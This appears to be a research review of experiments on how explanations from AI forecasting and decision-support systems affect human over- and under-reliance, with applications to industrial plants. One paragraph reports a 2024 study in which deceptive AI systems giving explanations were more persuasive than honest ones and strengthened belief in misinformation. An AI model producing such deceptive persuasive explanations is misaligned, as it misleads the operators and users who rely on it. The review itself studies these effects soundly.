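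Among 5,728 high-risk ratings, seeing an explanation lowered the accuracy of the final decision by about 3.5 percentage points when the explanation did not list college education, and by about 14 points when it did. The 10.4-point difference is the main result. With only six centres, differences between them could partly explain the 3.5-point drop. They are less likely to explain the 10.4-point difference, because it comes from comparing two kinds of case within the same centres.

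Most of the extra loss of accuracy came from overrides. When counsellors kept the high rating, listing college education made no statistically significant difference. When they lowered it, their decisions were about 21 points less accurate than expected from the other comparisons. A counsellor can only lower a high rating, so a wrong override means rejecting a correct warning, and the effect was mainly under-reliance. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall result because counsellors chose which ratings to override.

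Wan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the list drew counsellors' attention to their disagreement with the model about degrees, and away from other relevant facts, such as the person's age or how long they had already been unemployed. The regression results offer some support for this. Without explanations, overrides were about 43 points less accurate than accepted ratings in most cases, but only about 16 points less where college education would have been on the list. The counsellors' doubts about how the model rated graduates therefore seem to have had some value. When they saw the list, the gap in those cases grew to nearly 28 points. But nobody measured what the counsellors looked at, so the attention account remains a hypothesis. Seeing a claim they thought was wrong may instead have lowered their opinion of the whole forecast.

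A similar mistake could happen in maintenance. Suppose a model forecasts that a bearing will fail, and the explanation lists a new lubricant first and rising vibration second. The engineer knows that the new lubricant is better than the old one, so she cancels the alarm. But the plant may have tried the lubricant first on machines that already had problems. If so, the model has learned a useful correlation. The plant could check its records to see whether machines failed more often after engineers overrode alarms that listed the lubricant than after they overrode other alarms.

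The counsellors at the employment service received no feedback on the accuracy of their ratings, whereas a pulp mill operator might soon notice that certain kinds of override turn out badly. The experiment also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed many people's chances of finding work.

### Feeling surer when the reasons are familiar

People may also be too easily satisfied by an explanation that agrees with them. In *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) used the same experiment to study how confident the counsellors were in their final ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first identified the seven factors that best accounted for the counsellors' own ratings, including age, a past spell of long unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy, then counted how many of these appeared among the six factors in each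 explanation.

The effect of seeing the explanations on counsellors' confidence was 0.28 points higher when the two lists had at least four factors in common than when they had none. This difference shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group included all cases with up to two factors in common, so it was substantial only at the extremes. The seven factors are also an imperfect measure of what counsellors believed, because they had seen the model's rating before giving their own.

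The researchers argue that counsellors mistook a statement about the model for one about the world. If the list includes "over 56", that age raised the model's risk score. A counsellor who already thinks that older people struggle to find work may take the entry as independent confirmation. This resembles the engineer's double counting of a vibration reading, except that the counsellor contributes a belief rather than a measurement.

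This extra confidence probably leads to over-reliance, although the analysis measured only confidence and did not test whether decisions got worse. In a plant, operators might accept forecasts faster and open fewer sensor plots when the explanation names their favourite variables. If those forecasts were no more accurate than the rest, the operators would be less careful for no good reason.

In the pulp and copper study, Zhang and colleagues argue that explanations built around the variables operators consider essential could increase trust and give operators a basis for judging forecasts, even if those variables don't match the model's internal workings. Operators would probably find such explanations easier to understand. But the explanations would not be faithful to the model, and the employment results suggest that they would make people feel surer.

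### Seeing the workings and missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people the whole calculation avoids these problems. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Three of the experiments also varied whether the model used two facts about the apartment or eight.

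The two-input model was easy to follow:

price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula works fairly well for ordinary apartments but fails when the number of bathrooms is out of proportion to the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, including more than $1 million for the bathrooms. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price.

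| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the calculation correct this error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| **2** | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the US | Yes |
| **3** | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| **4** | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

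The effect was modest. The test statistics from the first experiment imply that people who saw the calculation stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's price, which the screen rounded to $1.5 million. In the second experiment, the difference was about $6,700 on a price of about $150,000. For a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how close people stayed to the model's price.

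People who saw the two-input model's formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, and in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Plant managers who asked staff only whether they understood and trusted the model would have judged this display a success.

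Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed errors to information overload, arguing that people busy with the numbers in the formula failed to notice the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference. In the third experiment, people thought about each apartment before they saw the model, which may have helped them notice the layout themselves.

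But the simpler display added only three numbers, which is hardly overwhelming. People may have found the price more convincing once they could see how it added up, and a warning would weaken that effect too. The case for overload is stronger for the display with all eight inputs. In the first two experiments, people who saw it made the least accurate guesses about the model and the largest errors on ordinary apartments. They also moved further from the model's prices, although accepting those prices would have been more accurate on average. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

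Detailed explanations can therefore lead people to over-rely on the model in unusual cases, because they miss what is odd, and to under-rely on it in ordinary ones, because the detail confuses them. In a plant, over-reliance would show up as large forecast errors that nobody corrected during start-ups, changes of raw material and other unusual conditions. To test the effect of the details, the plant could show them for a random selection of forecasts and compare those forecasts with the rest. If operators chose when to open the detailed view, the comparison would be misleading, because they are more likely to open it when something already looks wrong.

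The participants were not property experts and had only a small payment at stake. An experienced operator might immediately spot a plant reading as unusual as the three bathrooms. But the formula was far simpler than anything a neural network's explanation could show, and operators often watch several screens at once.

### Long, confident and empty explanations

The wording of an explanation could also affect how readily people accept a forecast. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) tested this with 116 business students in Turkey, using a decision support system (DSS). Each student received 30 charts that supposedly showed stock prices, each with a forecast for the next period, a 95% interval and a written explanation. The students could change the forecast, the interval or both.

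The explanations differed in length and tone. Short ones were at most a line and a half, and long ones were four or five lines. Confident ones used words such as "definitely", and tentative ones used words such as "probably". For example, in one version a new government subsidy was "certainly responsible" for a price rise, and in another it "may have led to" the rise.

The paper's abstract reports that long, confident explanations were more effective at getting people to accept interval forecasts, but the detailed results are weaker. Students who received long, confident explanations changed the width of the intervals by 13.7% on average, compared with 16.9% for long, tentative explanations and about 16% for both kinds of short explanation. But they changed 54% of the intervals, compared with 51% for students who received short, tentative explanations. Wording made no significant difference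 to how often or how much students changed the forecasts themselves. The researchers had hypothesized that longer explanations and confident explanations would each be more persuasive, and concluded that neither hypothesis held up.

Even the small effect on intervals is uncertain, because the analysis treated the 3,480 responses as independent although each student gave 30 of them. Some students probably change nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the data contain less information than the significance tests assumed.

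How useful the students found an explanation mattered more than its form. In a subgroup of 47 who rated each explanation, students changed 55% of the forecasts whose explanations they considered misleading and 27% of those whose explanations they considered helpful. Their final forecasts were also more accurate when they considered the explanation helpful. This doesn't prove that good explanations led them to accept the forecasts, because students may have rated some explanations as misleading because they already disagreed with the forecast.

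On average, the students found the explanations somewhat helpful, even though these didn't describe how the forecasts were calculated. The researchers had generated the price series artificially and produced the forecasts by exponential smoothing, which uses only past values and gives more weight to recent ones. No subsidy had affected the prices or the forecasts. But the explanations made sense of the charts, and the students had no way to discover the mismatch.

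An explanation can have even less content than this. In 1978, the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz used the term "placebic" for information that works like a placebo, and Eiband and colleagues later studied how placebic explanations affect trust in intelligent systems. A placebic explanation of a forecast might be "Kappa will be high because the current inputs indicate a high value", which is phrased as a reason but gives the operator no information beyond the forecast itself. Gönül and colleagues gave every student an explanation, so their experiment can't show whether an irrelevant one is more persuasive than none. However, they cite an earlier study by Lawrence and others in which both technical and managerial explanations made people more willing to accept the forecasts.

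Language models make this concern more pressing because they can easily produce a long, confident explanation for any forecast. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive AI systems with explanations were more convincing than honest systems and could strengthen belief in misinformation. This is only indirect evidence about industrial forecasts, where people can often check the outcome and there may be no intent to deceive. But an operator who reads a plausible argument for a wrong forecast faces a similar difficulty. The weak results of the 2006 experiment offer little reassurance, because the wording differences it tested were tiny compared with what a language model can do when it answers an operator's objections one by one.

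If wording alone persuades people, it should make them more willing to follow both sound and unsound forecasts, reducing under-reliance on the sound ones and increasing over-reliance on the unsound ones. A plant could check for this pattern after adding written explanations to its forecasts. Suppose staff had followed 70% of the forecasts that proved right and 40% of those that proved wrong. If these figures rose to 85% and 55%, the explanations would have made staff more compliant but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. If they changed to 85% and 25%, the explanations would probably have helped, provided nothing else had changed.

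## What controlled experiments found

In a controlled experiment, researchers use cases whose right answers they already know and decide at random who sees an explanation. This lets them measure how the explanation affects the accuracy of people's decisions, separately from other differences between the groups. Most experiments have found that explanations change accuracy very little on average. In several, people who saw explanations accepted more of the model's right answers but also more of its wrong ones.

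### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance using only people's final decisions. But a final decision doesn't show whether the model influenced it. An engineer who agrees with a false alarm may have deferred to the model, or may have already believed that the machine would fail.

Many researchers therefore ask for a judgement before people see the model's output, and for another afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them worked this way. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give formulas for two measures that this procedure makes possible:

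relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person switched to the model's right answer) ÷ (cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the model was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person kept their own right answer) ÷ (cases in which the first judgement was right and the model was wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse. Someone who could always tell whether the model was right would score 1 on both. The measures exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment.

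For forecasts of quantities, researchers measure how far people move towards the model's number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's forecast − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 units, the model forecasts 140, and the planner settles on 130. The planner has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the model's forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the planner ignored the model, and 1 means that the planner adopted its forecast. The weight doesn't measure how far the planner should have moved, because that depends on actual sales. If sales are 140, the planner should have adopted the model's forecast. If they are 110, the ideal weight was 0.25, and moving to 130 doubled the planner's error from 10 units to 20.

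Asking people for a first judgement can change what they do. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (*AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, 2025) point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may cling to their first guess once they have stated it. In the apartment-price experiments, for instance, people who gave their own estimates first were not significantly worse at correcting the model's error when they saw its formula. Control room operators usually see the forecast from the start, so experiments that ask for a first judgement may make people look more independent than they would be on shift.

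### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

An invented example shows how the two measures combine. In 100 cases, engineers and a model disagree about whether a machine will fail, and the model is right in 60. Without explanations, the engineers accept 75% of the model's right answers and resist 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and resist 30%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
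|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted, out of 60** | 45 | 54 |
| **Wrong answers resisted, out of 40** | 24 | 12 |
| **Right decisions, out of 100** | 69 | 66 |
| **Model's answers accepted in total** | 61 | 82 |

With explanations, the engineers gained nine right decisions by accepting more good advice but lost twelve by accepting more bad advice, a net loss of three. If they also reported more trust in the model, which would fit their behaviour, a manager who judged the explanations by the questionnaire, or by how often staff followed the model, would wrongly conclude that they had worked.

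The same change in behaviour would have improved decisions if the model had been right more often. If it were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the engineers would make 72 right decisions without explanations and 78 with them. The two totals would be equal if the model were right in two thirds of the disagreements. So a rise in the accuracy of decisions doesn't prove that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad, as Schoeffer and colleagues also point out.

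An experiment on drone security had a similar result. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with some experience of machine learning checked 20 verdicts from a model that detects cyberattacks on drones. Six of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. A second group also had a dashboard with Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and a tool for changing the inputs. The third group could ask a language model about the same calculations and got answers in ordinary sentences.

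| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| **Right decisions** | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but also much more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the model was wrong. Someone who accepted all 20 of the model's verdicts would have been right 70% of the time. People without explanations did worse because they rejected too much good advice. People who talked to the language model were right about 70% of the time, and the dashboard group did slightly better. In a plant where a missed fault costs far more than a wasted inspection, the greater tendency to abandon correct judgements might matter more than the gain in accuracy.

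Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people no explanation, an explanation based on important features, one based on examples, or both kinds. None of the explanations improved any measure of reliance. People relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations included examples, although these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

### The average effect across many experiments

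Individual experiments disagree, partly because each uses its own task, model and display. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Its main comparison, which covers 7,706 participants, is between people who saw a model's output with an explanation and people who saw only the output.

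Haag expresses each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much accuracy varies from person to person, so that results from different tasks can be averaged.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with explanations against AI alone** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
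| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| **AI with explanations against no support** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. In the drone experiment, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of this size would raise accuracy by about one point. The effect of 0.52 compared with no support would raise it by nearly six points, but that includes the benefit of the AI's answer as well as the explanation. Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the answer.

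Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or the removal of participants after assignment. The 17 low-risk studies showed no statistically significant benefit from explanations, while the four high-risk studies showed the largest benefit. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The remaining studies are therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of a point or two.

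The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution is the only type in the table whose interval excludes zero, but it also has the narrowest interval, and the differences between the three averages could be due to chance. These results give a company no good reason to choose a product because it offers counterfactual explanations rather than feature attribution bars, or the reverse.

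Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had found much the same with only nine articles. Their average effect for explanations over AI alone was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in a new study of this kind would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so an average near zero is a poor guide to how a particular display will affect a particular group of people. Effects seem to vary somewhat less in Haag's larger collection, where removing five unusual results eliminated most of the variation that chance could not explain and left the average at 0.10.

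*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) appears more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But those experiments may also have used better models or more suitable tasks than the experiments without explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The analysis also found that people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two alone, which is consistent with earlier evidence that the combination does worse.

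### Why these averages don't settle numerical forecasts

Both meta-analyses of explanations cover only classification, in which people choose among fixed answers. Classification fits some industrial questions well, such as whether an engine will fail within 30 cycles, but it fits forecasts of load, demand or Kappa less well because a person can partly accept such a forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts a load of 500 MW, a dispatcher expects 460 MW, and the dispatcher settles on 480 MW. If the load turns out to be 480 MW, the compromise is exactly right, although both original forecasts were off by 20 MW. The dispatcher improved on the model without needing to know whether it was wrong. Someone choosing between "will fail" and "won't fail" has no halfway answer, so they can improve on the model only by working out when it is wrong.

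Explanations could therefore do more good with numbers than with classifications, by helping people choose a better weight, but they could also do more harm. If a convincing explanation had moved the dispatcher all the way to 500 MW, the dispatcher would have lost the benefit of combining two imperfect estimates. Haag suggests continuous estimates as a subject for later work. The averages give reason to doubt that explanations of numerical forecasts will automatically help, but they don't measure the effects of those explanations.

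The participants in these experiments also differ from people who work in plants. They were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. An experiment at Siemens, by contrast, tested factory workers on their own products.

### Written explanations against a plain probability

Most explanations in Haag's collection are charts, highlighted features or examples. Language models can now write an argument for each answer, which people can read without learning how a Shapley value works. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help people catch errors.

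In one experiment, 100 people solved ten visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Twenty people saw the AI's answers with an explanation written by a language model, and another 20 saw them with a probability for each option. The other three groups had a heat map, the answer alone or no help.

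When the AI was wrong, people who read the written explanations rejected its choice and found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. Each group faced 80 wrong answers in total, so these rates amount to about 13 and 30 corrected answers. The difference across all four groups with AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, because people with written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% against 75.8%.

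Another weakness of the comparison is that the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a different network called DCNet. The two groups therefore saw different mistakes, and DCNet's may have been easier to notice. The result is a good reason to include a plain probability in any trial of written explanations, but it doesn't show that a probability is better than a written explanation.

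The same researchers found the opposite on another task. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that answered six correctly. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for every group.

| | Right answers accepted | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **Probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
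| **Explanation by an expert** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **Explanation by the language model** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, and the group that read them was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This may be because readers can check a written argument about a logic question against the question itself, which contains everything they need. An argument about next month's demand is harder to check because part of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Even on the logic questions, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

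Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at catching errors. They correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction scored higher than the AI. The share was similar among people who read neutral explanations and lower among those who read explanations designed to persuade.

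### Doctors and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and others at the University of Michigan tested explanations in a situation where they ought to be especially useful, when a model relies on something the user knows is irrelevant. Their trial appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

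The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, with 73% accuracy. Six more cases included a model's predictions. For each prediction, 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map on the chest X-ray showing the areas the model had used. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density.

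| Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers deliberately made the heat maps obviously wrong. Clinicians know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia, so the researchers expected the heat maps to lead them to ignore the prediction. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points compared with having no AI. Adding the explanations recovered only about two of those points, and the difference was not significant.

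The trial's result may apply more to heat maps than to explanations in general. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not how, so a doctor has to work out that a bright patch over a bone indicates a problem with the model. Jabbour said afterwards that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Nobody in the trial saw a text explanation such as "age over 80 raised the pneumonia score", which would have stated the problem directly. The cases were also part of an online survey, where a wrong diagnosis harmed no one. Still, the result suggests that an engineer may overlook a bar chart that attributes a large share of a failure forecast to an irrelevant sensor, even if the problem seems obvious to the chart's designers.

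Later medical studies have mostly confirmed that wrong predictions strongly influence people's decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave similar cases to 259 clinicians. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. When the software withheld the wrong predictions and clinicians were told that the decision was left to them, accuracy was 55%. But clinicians then failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI literacy lessons did not eliminate automation bias among clinicians using a language model for diagnosis.

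With a good model, explanations have again improved accuracy little beyond what the prediction alone achieved. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

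Experience seems to affect both how much people gain from explanations and how likely they are to follow wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites work on skin diagnosis by Xu and others, in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Both findings would make sense if people with less knowledge of their own rely more on the model, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations might then help new operators most on ordinary days, but also put them most at risk of following a wrong forecast when a sensor fails.

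### Why trust questionnaires can't replace these measures

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than recording their judgements before and after each output. But a trust score covers the system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people can distinguish the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong, which appropriate reliance requires.

Trust scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it. Even a perfect correlation would not show that trust improves decisions, since following advice more often can make them worse, as in the example of the 100 disagreements.

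Questionnaires can also miss large changes in behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found that average trust was almost the same for the dashboard (4.20 out of 5) and the conversation (4.23). Yet when the AI's verdict was wrong, people using the dashboard kept their own correct judgement more than twice as often as people using the conversation.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for measured accuracy. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when an explanation followed. Confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

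Whether people say they want explanations also does not predict how they will use them. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. In the survey, 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

The explanations people rate highest do sometimes lead to the best decisions. On the logic questions, people gave the language model's explanations the highest scores for trust and understanding. Those explanations also led to the best decisions, though nobody could have known that from the ratings alone.

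A plant can measure reliance directly by replaying old forecasts with known outcomes. Staff give their own judgement on each case, see the forecast with or without an explanation, and then decide. The main difficulty is finding enough errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, 40 replayed cases contain about four wrong forecasts, which is too few to show whether staff resist them. The plant could include more wrong forecasts than normal, as Cohen and colleagues did, but staff who notice many mistakes in the test may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

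## Evidence from inspection, maintenance and control rooms

Few experiments on explanations have involved people doing their own industrial jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes one that did, in which workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged images of products whose true condition the researchers already knew.

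### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect, and that the AI could make mistakes. Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board, as is usual at Siemens. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

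The 56 participants were everyone available on one shift. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The other 48 had nearly 14 years of experience on average and made 9,600 judgements in total.

Senoner and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

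A worker who approved everything would judge 86% of the boards correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The researchers also ran a similar experiment with radiologists.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| **Right AI outputs accepted** | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
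| **Wrong AI outputs rejected** | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| **Defects or lesions found** | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 points. The effect was about one standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis. The workers took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did considerably worse than that, while 73% of those with heatmaps did better.

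Heatmaps helped workers accept the AI's right outputs and reject its wrong ones, but most of the gain came from accepting right outputs. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defective ones and giving low scores to three good ones. With heatmaps, the average worker accepted about ten more of the 195 right outputs and rejected about 0.5 more of the five wrong ones. Workers with heatmaps found on average three more of the 28 defects and rejected fewer than one good board each, compared with about eight without heatmaps.

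Every worker saw the same five AI errors, so the 96.9% rejection rate depends heavily on those five images. Subtler errors could have produced a very different rate. Workers also saw a higher share of defective boards (14%) than they normally do, which may have made them more watchful. But both groups saw the same boards, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between them. At least one of the researchers has since moved to EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers, according to the affiliations in the published version of Senoner and colleagues' paper. A replication by an independent team would be valuable.

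### Why radiologists didn't catch more errors

The radiologists' task had the same design. In an online survey, 113 American radiologists viewed 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one lung lesion, an area of abnormal tissue. All the radiologists saw an AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the AI's output.

Balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher for radiologists with heatmaps than for those without, entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. They reported lesions in about 10 of the 43 lesion-free X-rays, compared with about 14 for the group without heatmaps. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%.

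Senoner and colleagues had expected explanations to help experts reject wrong outputs as well as accept right ones. But radiologists rejected 50.8% of wrong outputs with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without them. The AI was wrong on only five images, so the drop is about a third of an image per radiologist. This is weak evidence that heatmaps made radiologists more gullible, and no evidence that heatmaps helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

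The most likely reason for the difference is that a factory worker could check the heatmap by eye. If it marked a corner of the board, the worker could compare that corner with the reference image and see whether a component was missing or the AI had reacted to dust. A radiologist had no lesion-free image of the same patient's lungs for comparison. When the heatmap marked a faint patch, the radiologist still had to decide what it was, and the marking may have made it look more suspicious.

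A further test, with people recruited online who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards, supports this account. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the workers'. The benefit therefore seems to have depended more on knowing where to look than on years of experience. But the circuit board AI was also more accurate than the AI used for diagnosis, and its heatmaps showed departures from a normal product rather than the regions behind a diagnosis. Either difference could have contributed.

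Forecasts are harder to check than circuit boards. A worker can see in an image that a component is missing, but a bearing that will fail next month may still be sound. If a heatmap of sensor histories highlights a jump in the digester temperature at nine o'clock, an operator can check a second thermometer to find out whether the jump was real, but can't yet examine the finished pulp to see whether Kappa will be 34. The Siemens result is therefore most relevant to forecasts that go wrong because of a visible fault in the inputs. It provides little evidence about forecasts that use correct readings but wrongly predict what will follow from them.

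### Automation in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear researchers have long studied how much an automatic system should reveal to the people who supervise it. They call automation transparent if operators can see what it is doing and why. Transparency in this sense includes more than explanations of single outputs. Most of the automation they have tested controls equipment rather than making forecasts, but the studies put trained crews in realistic control rooms, which research on explanations rarely does.

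*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual parts of the plant. This automation included interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold, and controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level steady. The crews appeared to perform better with the more transparent displays.

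In the third experiment, software carried out operating procedures for the crew and separate displays showed its activity, but the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise developers not to assume that transparency will help with automation that acts as an independent agent.

The third experiment differed from the others in at least two ways. The software did more of the crew's work, and information about the software appeared on separate displays. Either difference could explain the result. If the separate displays were the problem, an explanation of a Kappa forecast might help more beside the sensor plots that operators already watch than on another screen. A better layout might not help if the problem was that the crew had less to do.

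Transparency can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, as it did in a 2009 simulator experiment cited in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020). The paper also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, where hiding the automation was disastrous. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing expected the software to work unnoticed and left it out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system whose behaviour they had no way to understand.

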